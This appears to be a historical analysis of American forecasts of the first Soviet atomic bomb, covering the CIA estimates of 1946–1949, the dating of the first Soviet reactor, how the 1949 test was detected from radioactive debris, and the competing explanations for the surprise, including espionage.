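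- James Rafferty of Union Carbide assumed that the Soviets lacked the basic knowledge that only the Americans had. He thought they would need at least ten years to build a gaseous diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by passing it as a gas through very fine barriers. Developing the barrier alone would take five.
- James White of Tennessee Eastman doubted that Soviet industry could make sufficiently precise equipment. Houghton reports no date from him.

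Only Bucher's estimate explicitly depended on German help. Carpenter's depended on the Soviets having the plans, but nothing in Houghton's account suggests that Carpenter explained how they would get them, or that any of the four referred to spies. Fuchs had been working at Los Alamos for nearly a year by then.

Carpenter's estimate of four or five years and Rafferty's of ten were for different kinds of plant, so the difference between them doesn't measure the value of stolen plans. Rafferty's own figures suggest that a working barrier design could save years, and he was right that the barrier was hard to make. According to Lowenhaupt, a Soviet defector later told the Americans that in 1947 the Soviets were offering a prize of 100,000 roubles for a suitable porous membrane. But time saved on the barrier would have brought forward an enriched-uranium bomb, not Joe-1, which used plutonium.

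Of the four, only Carpenter estimated the time needed for the kind of plant the Soviets used for their first bomb. Counting from June 1945, his estimate gives a date of mid-1949 to mid-1950 at the earliest. The Soviet plutonium plant must have been running for some months before the August test, so Carpenter was too pessimistic even though he assumed the Soviets had the plans. His error was still much smaller than Groves's.

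Groves became more confident as he listened to the executives. In June 1948 he wrote in the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviets could not have built a bomb within ten years even if the United States had sent them the complete blueprints on the day Japan surrendered. He noted that the diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had required 12,000 construction drawings and that the plans for the whole Oak Ridge project would weigh more than 230 tons. Houghton calls this mirror-imaging, assuming that a rival will do things the way one's own country did. The Oak Ridge plants enriched uranium, so their drawings showed the scale of the American effort but gave little idea of the minimum needed for one plutonium bomb.

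This argument also undermines the later belief that espionage explained the early test. If complete blueprints could not have produced a Soviet bomb before 1955, the partial information Fuchs passed on could not have produced one in 1949. Anyone who had accepted Groves's reasoning should have taken Joe-1 as evidence that he had misjudged Soviet industry, not as evidence that espionage had sped up the bomb.

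### Did Americans underrate Soviet science?

Soviet physicists had published enough before the war to show what they could do. Time reported that the two RAND researchers, Melville Ruggles and Arnold Kramish, had found from journals in the Library of Congress that Soviet nuclear physics in 1939 and 1940 was as advanced as any other country's. In 1940 two Soviet physicists, Flerov and Petrzhak, became the first to show that uranium atoms sometimes split without being struck by a neutron. American experimenters had looked for the effect and failed to find it. The Leningrad Radium Institute had the first cyclotron, a machine for accelerating atomic particles, on the European continent.

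The Soviet Academy of Sciences set up a uranium committee in April 1940, a few months after President Roosevelt created an American one. The German invasion in June 1941 halted the research, and the physicists resumed it on a laboratory scale after the German defeat at Stalingrad early in 1943. Ruggles and Kramish concluded that Americans should perhaps have been surprised that the Soviet bomb "took so long". They wrote after the test, when this was easier to say, but the journals had been available before it.

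Houghton thinks contempt for the Soviet Union distorted American judgement. He writes that President Truman thought the Soviets would "never" match the American achievement and, on hearing of the test, wondered how "those Asiatics" had managed it. Houghton's earlier dissertation argues more generally that analysts judged how well a country could build a particular weapon by their opinion of its science as a whole. This habit led them to underestimate the Soviet Union and, during the war, to overestimate Germany. American scientists admired German physics and believed that the German bomb project was well ahead of their own, when it was far behind.

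Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues discuss Houghton's later book on the subject, *The Nuclear Spies*, in *Book Review Roundtable*. They agree that many Americans doubted whether scientists could do good work under a communist dictatorship, but they offer other explanations for the intelligence failure. Houghton mainly blames the break-up of the centralised wartime intelligence organisation. Joshua Rovner replies that central control would have helped only if some office had held a better estimate, and Houghton's evidence suggests that none did.

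Another reviewer, Timothy McDonnell, emphasises access to evidence. The Americans learned the truth about the German project only after invading Europe, when they could question scientists and read captured papers. They had no such opportunity in the Soviet Union. This objection is persuasive, because the Americans had held a firm belief about Germany too and gave it up when they saw the evidence. It is also compatible with Houghton's claim about contempt, since contempt could shape the first guess, which nobody could then correct without access.

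Rovner and Nancy Gallagher argue that the government also excluded better-informed people. Many academic scientists respected Soviet research and warned that a bomb might come soon, but officials distrusted them because they had campaigned for international control of atomic energy. Gallagher goes further and suggests that Groves and his allies "manufactured and maintained" the consensus about slow Soviet progress, because the prospect of a long American monopoly strengthened the case for competing with Moscow.

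Groves's forecasts only partly support this accusation. He told the War Department that the Soviets would need seven to ten years at a peacetime pace, then told the House that five years was possible. He later told the Senate 15 to 20 years, but that figure assumed complete secrecy. Gallagher also presents Oppenheimer as one of the scientists whose knowledge of Soviet abilities contradicted the official view, which is hard to reconcile with Oppenheimer's letter of April 1948. In it, he expected the Soviets to lack a bomb for a long time. Asked about the letter at his security hearing in 1954, he called it "a bad guess".

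Contempt for Soviet science, as distinct from Soviet industry, explains less of the error than Houghton suggests. Even Groves expected Soviet scientists to master the physics within three years. His predicted dates were too late because he had a low opinion of Soviet industry, which Read and the executives shared. They doubted, with some basis in experience, that the country had enough technicians, precision tools and special materials.

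### What the Germans contributed

Groves and Bucher had both allowed for the possibility of German help, and the Soviets got it. Lowenhaupt writes that by the end of 1945 the Soviets had assembled well over a hundred technicians for atomic work, grouped around a few good scientists. Some had little choice. The scientist Adolf Krebs was interviewed in Germany and then put on a flight to Moscow without his consent.

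The groups worked on different problems. Nicolaus Riehl, who had made uranium metal for the German project at the Auer company, went to the Soviet Union in 1945 with six of his colleagues, and they produced the metal in quantity at Elektrostal. Gustav Hertz, a Nobel laureate who had discovered the gaseous diffusion method of separating isotopes, worked on isotope separation near Sukhumi on the Black Sea. Max Vollmer, a physical chemist, studied ways of making heavy water. Heinz Pose led a group of reactor physicists whom Western intelligence had trouble locating.

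Riehl's contribution bears most directly on the date of Joe-1, because the Soviet plutonium reactor ran on uranium metal. The reactor used graphite, so it did not require the processes that Hertz and Volmer were working on. The Soviet government awarded Riehl a Stalin Prize after the test. The Germans could not have brought the Soviets a proven reactor design, because their own wartime project never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. They had more to offer in metallurgy and experience with materials.

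The German scientists' help makes it harder to infer espionage from an early bomb, because German knowledge could shorten the work without any theft of American secrets. Groves had already allowed for German scientists in his three-year estimate for the science. An analyst who subtracted time for German help from Groves's forecast, and then attributed the remaining gap between the forecast and the test to spies, would be counting that help twice.

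### Peacetime output and a priority project

The larger error concerned the amount of effort the Soviet state would put into the bomb. A simple formula shows why this mattered so much. Suppose that a project requires an amount of work *W*, that a country's annual output is *Y*, and that its government gives the project a share *s* of that output. The time needed is then

*T* = *W* / (*s* × *Y*)

An economy with a third of America's output can finish in the same time if its government gives the project three times the share of that output. Economic statistics help an observer estimate output (*Y*), but the share (*s*) is a political choice. Groves recognised this when he told the House that the date depended on how "all-out" the effort was. Stalin gave the project a much larger share than the modest one Groves had assumed in his forecast for a peacetime programme.

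The formula is too simple in one respect, because a government cannot instantly turn wheat or coal into vacuum pumps, so the executives were right to ask about particular tools and skills. But a government can concentrate those too, by taking the best equipment and people from everything else. Read's ammonia plant was much better evidence about ordinary Soviet workers than about the engineers and managers whom Stalin would assign to his most important project.

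The managers he chose had run very large operations before. Lowenhaupt identifies the head of the atomic administration from late 1945 as Boris Vannikov, who had directed Soviet munitions production during the war. Avram Zavenyagin, who supervised the German groups, had built the industrial complex at Magnitogorsk in the Urals and a nickel works in northern Siberia. Both men had the kind of experience that made Groves valuable to the American project.

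The government also found labour and equipment outside the ordinary economy. Camp prisoners helped build the uranium enterprise in Central Asia, and prisoners of war helped build two institutes near Sukhumi. The Soviets dismantled factories in Central and Eastern Europe to supply the chemical industry the project required, but left the Bitterfeld calcium plant in place to produce for them. In the United States, a Soviet purchasing group bought about three million dollars' worth of goods that American intelligence later linked to the atomic programme, including machinery for a complete plant to extract radium from uranium waste. Purchased and captured equipment could supply some of the precision that White had thought was missing, though forced labour could not.

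The project did not need a large part of the Soviet workforce either. Ichikawa's figures for the uranium mines imply that the atomic administration had a little over 40,000 employees in April 1947. Even if including prisoners and outside suppliers' workers multiplied that number several times, the Soviet Union was large enough to supply them. The country's poverty hurt civilians, who went without, more than it delayed the first bomb.

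Gordin attributes the relative accuracy of the physicists' forecasts to physics being the one part of the work that "state terror" could not speed up. He also says that industry and uranium caused the longest delays, so the physics alone cannot have set the date. Both claims can be true if Stalin shortened the industrial work enough to bring the total close to the physicists' five or six years. The physicists forecast better than Groves because they gave industry less weight, but they did not foresee how Stalin would overcome the obstacles, and Gordin writes that nobody else had reckoned with him either.

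American intelligence had some evidence that the project was a priority. Krebs, who returned to Germany and defected to the West in early 1947, reported that a general with a staff of several other generals supervised the German scientists. He got the general's name slightly wrong, but it was recognisably Zavenyagin's. The appointment of such a man was a better guide to how quickly the Soviets might build a bomb than the overall state of their economy.

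## Turning resources into a predicted date

American analysts predicted when the Soviet Union would test a bomb by comparing the Soviet project with their own and estimating how far behind it was. They needed this comparison because no one can predict a test date just from how much ore or how many engineers a country has. Their predicted dates changed little between 1946 and 1949, but the analysts stated them with increasing confidence.

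### The official estimates, 1946 to 1949

ORE issued its first estimate on 31 October 1946, in one paragraph of a paper on several Soviet weapons programmes. It expected the Soviets to bring a bomb "to the stage of production" between 1950 and 1953 and to have a stockpile by 1956. ORE called forecasts this far ahead "at best educated guesswork". It had relied on what it knew of Soviet science and industry, on the record of Soviet and captured German scientists, and on "our own past experience". Steury thinks ORE fitted the other evidence into a framework drawn from American experience.

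On 15 December 1947 Hillenkoetter sent a memorandum to Senator Bourke Hickenlooper, who chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The CIA now doubted that the Soviets could produce a bomb before 1953 and was "almost certain" that they could not do so before 1951. The agency said it could not estimate a probable date.

Less than seven months later, the CIA gave Truman a probable date of mid-1953. It also called mid-1950 remotely possible, which is consistent with being almost certain that there would be no bomb before 1951. The probable date was new, but it was not based on new evidence of Soviet progress. Hillenkoetter told the president that nothing received since December required a change in the argument. He explained in the CIA's memorandum that the analysts still had to rely on American, British and Canadian experience to project their information forward.

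| Date of estimate | Issued by | Earliest date | Most probable date | Event predicted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | ORE | 1950 | None; range of 1950 to 1953 | A bomb at "the stage of production" | Steury |
| 1 June 1947 | American atomic intelligence analysts | January 1950 | None | A single bomb | Lowenhaupt |
| 15 December 1947 | CIA | 1951 | None; "doubtful" before 1953 | A bomb | Steury |
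| 6 July 1948 | CIA | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 | First bomb completed | CIA |
| 23 July 1948 | British Joint Intelligence Committee | None quoted | By January 1951 | A bomb | Steury |
| 20 September 1948 | CIA | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 | First bomb exploded | Gordin |
| July 1949 | Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee | Mid-1950, or mid-1951 with heavy water alone | Mid-1953 | First bomb | Burr (2009) |
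| 24 August 1949 | CIA | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 | First bomb | Steury |
| 20 September 1949 | ORE | Not quoted | Mid-1953 | First bomb | Burr |

History Commons lists a December 1946 report in which two British intelligence committees estimated the Soviet potential for producing atomic weapons by 1951, although that year may only have been the end of the period they considered.

ORE repeated the mid-1953 date on 20 September 1949 because it was out of touch with other parts of the government. Burr blames its detachment from scientific intelligence. An Air Force plane had picked up radioactive traces of the explosion on 3 September. On the day of ORE's paper, Vannevar Bush and other scientific advisers wrote to the Air Force chief of staff supporting the conclusion that the Soviets had exploded a bomb. The Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee issued an extended estimate for the military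 planners on 1 October, eight days after Truman's announcement.

### The rule behind the earliest date

The report of 1 June 1947 is the clearest example of how the analysts arrived at a date. They considered a worst case in which Soviet progress "from this date" matched the rate of the American project. This amounts to a simple rule:

predicted date = date the rival reaches a known stage + time the United States took from that stage to its first test

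The analysts used the first working reactor as the known stage. The Americans started theirs in Chicago on 2 December 1942 and tested their first bomb on 16 July 1945, 957 days or about 31 months later. In June 1947 the analysts believed the Soviets had made at most enough uranium metal for a very small pilot reactor like the one in Chicago, so for their worst case they assumed the Soviets had just reached the American position of December 1942. Adding 957 days to 1 June 1947 gives 13 January 1950, and the analysts named January 1950 as the "absolute lower limit" for a single bomb.

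This limit depended on two assumptions. One was that the Soviets could not work faster than the Americans had. The analysts could not know this, and there were reasons to doubt it, since the Soviets knew from the start that a bomb was possible. But the assumption has held up well. Gordin writes that no country has ever built a bomb in less time than the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, took.

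The assumption about the starting date was weaker. The analysts did not know whether or when the first Soviet reactor had started, so they counted from the date of their own report. If they had written the same report six months later with no new information, their "absolute" limit would also have been six months later. A true worst case would have allowed for a reactor already running without their knowledge.

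The same arithmetic probably explains the later limit of mid-1950. Lowenhaupt recalls a general feeling that the first Soviet pilot reactor had started in mid- to late 1947, and he calls this belief crucial to the minimum estimate. Adding 31 months to late 1947 gives mid-1950. By July 1949 the committee also had evidence of a completed plutonium extraction plant, which supported that date.

The analysts meant the earliest date to be cautious. In its note on the July 1949 estimate, the State Department explained that military planners placed a high priority on being safe. The committee had therefore assumed that the Soviets would solve their remaining problems "in a reasonably expeditious manner".

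### When the first Soviet reactor started

Igor Kurchatov's laboratory in Moscow started its first reactor, F-1, at 6 p.m. on 25 December 1946. Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina describe the day in a 2025 history of the Kurchatov Institute, as the laboratory is now known. The team laid the last of the reactor's 62 layers at 2 p.m. Kurchatov then took the controls and began withdrawing the cadmium rods that held back the chain reaction. The reactor ran for about four hours that evening, and Lavrenty Beria, the security chief who oversaw the atomic project, came to see it the next day.

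Lowenhaupt, citing a 1967 Soviet book, and Nuclear Weapon Archive's *The World's Oldest Operating Reactor* give the same date and hour. All of these accounts may go back to the laboratory, so their agreement does not strongly confirm it. The more realistic calcium specifications that reached Bitterfeld in February 1947 are better evidence, because they fit a laboratory that had been working with a real reactor for a few weeks.

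F-1 was also a fair match for the Chicago reactor because it was a small research reactor that used natural uranium and graphite and first ran at only 10 watts.

Adding the American interval of 957 days to the correct date, 25 December 1946, gives a very different forecast of 8 August 1949. The Soviets tested Joe-1 three weeks after that, on 29 August. They took 978 days to get from their first reactor to their first bomb, 2 percent longer than the Americans.

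The January 1950 limit was wrong because its starting date was too late. The analysts assumed that the Soviets had reached the reactor stage on 1 June 1947, but they had reached it more than five months earlier.

### What the match can and cannot show

The Soviets took about as long as the Americans to go from a first reactor to a bomb, so their pace over that period was not unusually fast. Anyone who thinks the bomb came too soon to have been built without espionage has to point to something before December 1946, when the first Soviet reactor started up, or argue that the Soviets should have been much slower than the Americans from then on.

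The match in timing cannot show that espionage saved no time, because there were good reasons to expect the Soviets to be slower. The Soviet Union was poorer, had worse ore and had just fought a ruinous war. But its scientists had German help, stolen information and the knowledge that a bomb would work. If shortages added a year to the Soviet project and stolen designs took a year off, the interval would be the same as if neither had had any effect.

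Spying may also have affected the starting date. Nuclear Weapon Archive reports that F-1 was apparently based on an American reactor, the Hanford 305, whose design the Soviets had presumably obtained through espionage. If that is right, stolen information could have helped Kurchatov finish F-1 by Christmas 1946. Correcting the starting date would then explain why the forecast failed, but theft would still be part of the explanation.

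The rule also treats the first reactor as the starting point for all later work, but the Soviet project began work on its production reactor before its first reactor, F-1, ran. According to Kovalchuk and colleagues, the laboratory began this work in the spring of 1945, and Kurchatov chose the design that summer. The government approved the site in the Urals in December 1945, a year before F-1 ran. F-1 did help, by producing plutonium for study and allowing materials to be tested under radiation.

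The production reactor reached its design power in June 1948, about 18 months after F-1 started. The plutonium separation plant opened on 22 December 1948 and the metallurgical plant in February 1949. The Soviets had enough plutonium for a bomb by mid-1949 and made the bomb's components in August. A delay at any of these plants could have postponed the test by several months and spoiled the match, even if F-1 had started on the same day.

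The prediction also depends on the stage from which the count starts. Gordin puts the whole American project at three and a half years. If the count starts on 11 February 1943, when the State Defence Committee put Kurchatov in charge of the uranium work, the rule predicts a Soviet bomb in August 1946, three years too early. If it starts on 20 August 1945, when the Soviet leadership set up a Special Committee to run the atomic project, the rule predicts February 1949, six months too early. Starting from the first reactor gives the best result, but a forecaster in 1947 would have had no strong reason to prefer it to the date when the full effort began.

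Still, none of these three calculations makes Joe-1 early. At the American pace, a forecaster who knew the Soviet dates would have expected a bomb by August 1949 at the latest. Steury's objection to using American experience as a timeline is fair, since the analysts had little reason to think the two projects would run at the same speed. But the American interval turned out to be nearly right. The analysts would have come much closer if they had known when to start counting and had not expected the Soviets to be slower.

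### Why the most probable date was so late

The wrong starting date explains only a small part of the error in the mid-1953 forecast. If the analysts thought the first Soviet reactor had started in the second half of 1947, mid-1953 gave the Soviets about 67 to 72 months to get from there to a bomb. The Americans had taken 31. A second version of the rule includes this difference in pace:

predicted date = date of first reactor + *k* × 31 months

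Here *k* is the rival's expected development time divided by the American time. It was 1 for the mid-1950 date and between 2.1 and 2.3 for the mid-1953 date. The true figure was 1.02. The late starting date therefore accounts for roughly 6 to 11 months of the 46-month error in the mid-1953 date. The other 35 to 40 months came from expecting the Soviets to work at less than half the American speed.

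Steury thinks part of this expectation came from the analysts' faith in export controls and in the shortage of foreign uranium.

The analysts had also heard that the project was in trouble, and in June 1947 they wrote that it was "not proceeding well". On 6 July 1948 the CIA told Truman that "the highest Soviet authority" had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947. The report may have been true, but it was poor evidence of a late bomb. Stalin would have judged progress against his own timetable, which the CIA admitted it did not know, and he could have been angry about delays in a project that was still years ahead of the American forecast. The news was also about a year old when the CIA passed it on, and the Soviet production reactor had by then been at its design power for two weeks.

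In July 1948, the CIA raised its estimate of Soviet uranium reserves. It therefore raised its forecast of how many bombs the Soviets could build, but it did not consider a first bomb before mid-1953 any more likely. The agency now expected at most 20 bombs in 1955 if the Soviets completed their first in 1953, or 50 if they completed it in 1950, which is about ten a year in either case.

The CIA may also have shared the habit of predicting a bomb in "five years". Gordin sees it in the agency's memorandum of September 1948, in which mid-1950 was five years after the first nuclear explosions and mid-1953 was five years in the future. Earlier estimates also fit. The middle of ORE's first range was about the end of 1951, five years after October 1946. In December 1947 the CIA doubted that there would be a bomb before 1953, again about five years away. The pattern ended in 1949, when the analysts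 kept mid-1953 instead of moving the date a year later. It may be partly a coincidence, because a date that depends on the rival's first reactor will slip as long as nobody reports one.

ORE's estimates became more precise but less accurate. In 1946 it gave a range of years that began months after the actual test. By 1948 the CIA had chosen a date near the end of that range, although it told the president that it could not determine the exact status of the Soviet project.

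### What it meant to have a bomb

Gordin found that individual forecasts were vague about what counted as having a bomb. The official estimates were vague about this too, though less so. ORE's 1946 date was for bringing a bomb to the stage of production. In July 1948 the CIA gave dates for completing a first bomb, and two months later it gave the same dates for exploding one. The Soviets completed and exploded their first bomb close together, since they made the components of Joe-1 in the month they tested it. But according to Burr, the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951 and did not begin to produce them in quantity until 1953.

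If by "the stage of production" ORE meant production in quantity, its 1946 estimate of 1950 to 1953 was quite good. But it also expected a stockpile to take until 1956, so it may have meant only the first few bombs. The later estimates were clearly wrong, because they explicitly gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first bomb.

The test surprised the Air Force, which then overestimated what the Soviets could do. In an October 1949 estimate of Soviet atomic capabilities against the United States and Britain, its intelligence branch judged that the Soviets could already deliver atomic weapons to targets in the American northwest. They did not yet have a usable atomic force, and Burr says the estimate had little to do with the real situation.

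### How early was Joe-1?

The table measures the mismatch against each benchmark, taking mid-1950, mid-1951 and mid-1953 as 1 July of those years.

| Forecast | Predicted date | When Joe-1 came |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, most probable date | Mid-1953 | 46 months earlier |
| Joint committee, if the Soviets used only heavy water | Mid-1951 | 22 months earlier |
| British Joint Intelligence Committee | January 1951 | 16 to 17 months earlier |
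| CIA, earliest possible date | Mid-1950 | 10 months earlier |
| June 1947 report, absolute lower limit | January 1950 | 4 to 5 months earlier |
| American interval, counted from the real start of F-1 | 8 August 1949 | 3 weeks later |

The 46-month figure makes the surprise look largest, and it is the right one for judging the CIA's main forecast. But a "most probable" date is a weak standard on its own, because an analyst who thinks any date from 1950 to 1956 is possible may reasonably name 1953 and will often be wrong by a year or two. The CIA attached no percentages to its dates, so we can't calculate how surprised it should have been by, for example, a bomb in 1951.

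The 10-month figure reflects a more serious failure, because the test fell outside the whole range of dates the CIA had considered. The agency had called mid-1950 only remotely possible, so it gave almost no weight to anything earlier. The test also came before January 1950, which the analysts had called an absolute limit. A bomb in 1951 would have embarrassed the CIA, but it would have fallen within the range the agency had given the president.

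Some later accounts make the gap even larger. Kovalchuk and colleagues write that, until the test, foreign intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviet Union could not develop a nuclear weapon before 1955. That would put the test more than five years ahead of the prediction, but none of the American or British estimates in the table supports the 1955 date.

People who tried to explain the surprise counted from different predicted dates. Hillenkoetter counted from the earliest date when he told Congress that the CIA had been wrong by only a few months. According to Lowenhaupt, he also set up a Nuclear Intelligence Panel to find out why the analysts had put that date in mid-1950, 10 months after the test. Those who said the spies had given Stalin the bomb years ahead of time counted from the most probable date. Most of that longer gap came from the analysts' belief that the Soviets would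 take more than twice as long as the Americans.

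## From the detected test to the arrest of Klaus Fuchs

American officials had to establish that the Soviet Union had tested a bomb before they could ask why it had come early. The Soviet government kept the test secret, and the Americans learned of it from radioactive dust. Even after Truman announced the test, Burr writes, the Soviet government did not admit to testing a weapon and tried to give the impression that it had possessed the bomb since 1947.

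### Alert number 112

The search for such dust began in September 1947, when General Dwight Eisenhower, then Army chief of staff, made the Army Air Forces responsible for detecting foreign nuclear activity by its physical traces. By the spring of 1949, AFOAT-1, the secret office that took over the work, was running a network of routine air patrols with filters to catch debris from an atmospheric test. It had not yet combined the filters with seismic and acoustic instruments. It might have missed a test held a year earlier.

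On 3 September 1949 a WB-29 weather plane flew a routine mission from Misawa in Japan to Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska. Technicians checked its filters with a Geiger counter and found radioactive traces. This was the network's 112th alert. Natural events such as earthquakes had caused the previous 111, so nobody could assume this one meant a bomb.

Hillenkoetter was cautious when he reported the finding on 9 September. In his *Report of Surveillance* (1949) he wrote that planes had collected contaminated air between 3 and 7 September, with more radioactivity than anyone had observed since the American tests at Eniwetok in 1948. He listed four possible causes:

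- an atomic explosion in Asia
- volcanic activity
- gases from the Hanford works, which winds might have carried west and then back east
- waste or an explosion at a Soviet bomb plant

He added that there were reports of volcanic activity in the northern Japanese islands on 2 September.

Several groups then checked the evidence separately. The Air Force sent more planes, and its contractor Tracerlab analysed the debris. After an American warning, British planes sampled the same air mass north of Scotland. Britain's next routine flight was not due until 14 September and could have missed it. The US Navy had been collecting rainwater in Alaska and Washington since April to check for test debris, and Burr calls the Navy's results critically important. The Weather Bureau traced the winds back and dated the explosion to between 27 and 29 August.

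On 19 September AFOAT-1 reported that the Soviets had exploded a plutonium bomb between 27 and 30 August. Louis Johnson, the secretary of defense, did not believe it and thought a Soviet reactor might have blown up. According to Houghton, the Atomic Energy Commission assembled a committee under Vannevar Bush to review the evidence, with Oppenheimer and William Penney, the head of the British bomb programme, among its members. The committee endorsed the finding, but Johnson and even Truman still had doubts.

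The doubters' reaction was understandable, because a report that contradicts a firm forecast by nearly four years may be wrong. The observed result is a premise of the four-step inference, and in this case several laboratories had confirmed it. The doubters held on to the forecast for longer than the evidence justified.

Officials were also unsure whether to tell the public. Carlton Savage (1949), a State Department official, recorded that on the evening of 19 September he and several colleagues began drafting answers to likely questions. Two days later President Truman was not ready to speak. The American and British foreign ministers advised against an announcement, and Truman's press secretary thought that Americans, who were facing possible strikes, had about all the bad news they could stand. At 9 a.m. on 23 September Savage heard that Truman would speak at 11. Truman announced an "atomic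 explosion", which could have meant a reactor accident as well as a bomb. He did not explain how the Americans knew, but Soviet spies at the British Embassy found out and told Moscow.

### What the debris could show

Splitting an atom leaves two lighter atoms. Most of these fission products are radioactive and decay at known rates, so they work as a clock. Suppose that an explosion produces two of them in a known ratio *R*₀, and that the first decays at a rate *λ*₁ and the second at a slower rate *λ*₂. If a laboratory later measures the ratio *R*, the time since the explosion is

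*t* = ln(*R*₀ / *R*) / (*λ*₁ − *λ*₂)

Barium-140, for example, loses half its atoms in about 13 days and zirconium-95 in about 64 days. The ratio of barium to zirconium therefore halves about every 16 days, and a 4 percent error in measuring it shifts the date by about a day. The American laboratories could use samples collected over the Pacific to date the test to within a few days.

The same method distinguishes a bomb from a reactor. A bomb makes all its fission products in an instant, so every pair of isotopes gives the same date, whereas a reactor makes them over weeks or months, so the pairs give different dates. A volcano releases natural radioactivity but no fresh fission products. Roderick Spence, whose group at Los Alamos analysed a sample independently of Tracerlab, reported on 4 October that most of the activity came from fission products probably no more than a month old.

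Debris also shows what a bomb was made of. Plutonium and uranium-235 split into the same elements but in different proportions, with plutonium yielding several times as much ruthenium-106, for example. AFOAT-1 concluded that the Soviet bomb had a plutonium core inside a uranium tamper, a heavy shell that holds the core together for an instant longer and reflects neutrons back into it. A uranium tamper leaves uranium-237 in the debris, which forms when fast neutrons strike some of its atoms and has a half-life of about a week.

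An analyst who knew why plutonium bombs needed implosion could also infer from the debris that the Soviets had mastered it. Implosion squeezes the plutonium with a surrounding layer of explosives. Plutonium from a reactor contains some plutonium-240, which splits spontaneously and releases neutrons. If a bomb brings its plutonium together too slowly, these neutrons start the chain reaction early and the bomb fizzles. The Hiroshima bomb fired one piece of uranium into another, but Los Alamos had found in 1944 that this method was too slow for plutonium, so the Nagasaki bomb used implosion instead.

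Debris from the test could not show whether the Soviets had copied the American bomb. The explosion destroys the arrangement of the parts, including the shape of the explosive charges and the mechanism that fires them together, which were among the hardest parts of the design. Only a mixture of atoms survives. A copy of the Nagasaki bomb would have left plutonium and uranium in the air, but so would a bomb that Soviet physicists had designed independently, since natural uranium was a dense and obvious material for a tamper. An arbitrary choice that a second designer had no reason to repeat would have been good evidence of copying.

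The size of the explosion was little more help as evidence of espionage. The Lyncean Group (2016) gives a yield of about 22 kilotons, close to that of the Nagasaki bomb, and suggests that Soviet espionage may have made the two weapons very similar. In September 1949 the Americans did not have a good estimate of the yield. They later reviewed acoustic records and found weak signals from two stations, which helped them determine the time, place and size of the test more precisely. Even an accurate figure would not have established copying, because two plutonium bombs of similar size could have similar yields without one being a copy of the other.

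The Soviet leaders knew what their designers had worked from and wanted the explosion to resemble an American one. According to Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb* (2006), Beria telephoned a man elsewhere on the test site who had watched the American tests of 1946 and shouted, "Did it look like the American one?" The observer said that it did, which reassured Beria that the bomb had worked. But the look of a fireball is no better evidence than debris of where a design came from.

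### Explaining the surprise without Fuchs

The first explanation inside the CIA was that the estimates of domestic Soviet uranium, which analysts had worked out from prewar geology, were at fault. On 29 September, six days after Truman's announcement, Willard Machle wrote to Hillenkoetter about "the almost total failure of conventional intelligence" on the Soviet bomb, referring to these estimates. Steury takes him to mean that the CIA had failed to interpret its information, rather than to collect it. Early in 1949 an outside committee investigating ORE had complained of a "lack of coordination" in scientific intelligence.

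Machle was not a neutral critic, because he was the CIA's assistant director for scientific intelligence and the 24 August report that repeated the mid-1953 date bore the serial number of the scientific intelligence office. His diagnosis was also incomplete, since even those ore figures allowed enough uranium for a first bomb. But he was right to look for a fault in the forecast before an outside cause.

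Senior officials played down the error. On 12 October General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in a speech in Ohio that the explosion had come several months before the Chiefs' earliest estimates, according to N.Z. Press Association's *U.S. Defence Against Atomic Attack*. On 17 October Hillenkoetter told a closed hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that the estimate "was not too far off in the first place" and that he did not think the CIA had been "taken by surprise".

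This defence lasted until the chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, read aloud the mid-1953 date from the 1949 interagency estimate. Senator Eugene Millikin called it a "very bad mis-estimate". Representative Chet Holifield defended the CIA, saying that nobody could order intelligence out of Russia "like you order groceries in the morning". Holifield's point excuses the CIA's ignorance but not its confidence in naming a probable date.

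Senator Edwin Johnson, no relation to the secretary of defense, then asked how the Soviets had found the best method without "a little assistance from some place or the other". His question is a plain example of inferring espionage from resources, although he did not say what kind of help he suspected, and his words could have covered help from captured Germans as well as from spies.

The force of the question depends on what Johnson meant by "the best way." If he meant plutonium, the Soviets needed no spy, because the United States had revealed in August 1945 that plutonium was a route to a bomb, in the Smyth Report, its official account of the bomb project. He had a better case if he meant implosion, which the report left out and the American government still kept secret. Yet anyone with reactor plutonium would sooner or later discover that slower methods failed, so the Soviets would not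 have had to stumble on implosion among many good options. Soviet physicists had been the first to observe uranium splitting spontaneously, so they were well placed to notice the same problem in plutonium.

Johnson also had grounds for suspicion unrelated to Soviet resources. In 1946 a London court had convicted Alan Nunn May, a British physicist in the wartime project, of passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. A senator who remembered that case knew that Moscow had tried to steal atomic information and had partly succeeded, and could reasonably suspect further espionage no matter when the Soviet bomb arrived.

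Hillenkoetter's answer, that Soviet science was highly proficient, was unpopular. According to Houghton, Hillenkoetter warned the committee that Americans were deluding themselves if they thought Russian scientists "are dumb or something", but he and the members soon dropped the idea. Houghton writes that they came up with six reasons for the early bomb, none of which credited Soviet scientific ability. The table lists these reasons, with Houghton's public examples for five and Johnson's question for the other.

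| Explanation | Early example | What it says the Soviets had |
|---|---|---|
| The Smyth Report | Nearly every newspaper article in the days after Truman's announcement | Published knowledge |
| An earlier start | *New York Times*, 24 September 1949 | More time |
| Espionage | Senator Johnson, 17 October 1949 | Stolen knowledge |
| More uranium | George Racey Jordan, December 1949 | More material |
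| Fewer safety measures | Bernard Brodie and Eugene Rabinowitch, October 1949 | Less work to do |
| German scientists | *New York Times*, 24 September 1949 | Captured expertise |

Several of these explanations were partly right, but people used them loosely. The *New York Times* suggested that the Soviets might have been working since January 1939 and so had taken ten years rather than four. Counted from the same month, the American project took six and a half years, not the three and a half usually cited. Brodie, of Yale University, and Rabinowitch, an editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought the Soviets might have done without costly protection for their workers, which would have reduced the work needed. Neither man had direct evidence from a Soviet plant.

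The uranium story is the easiest to check. Jordan, a former Air Force major, claimed that Harry Hopkins, President Roosevelt's adviser, had helped send uranium and atomic documents to the Soviet Union in 1943 and 1944. A House committee took up the charge in December 1949. *Shipment of Atomic Material* (1950) contains testimony on the uranium shipments from the committee's senior investigator, Louis Russell. Some American companies had also sold uranium compounds to the Soviets with government approval.

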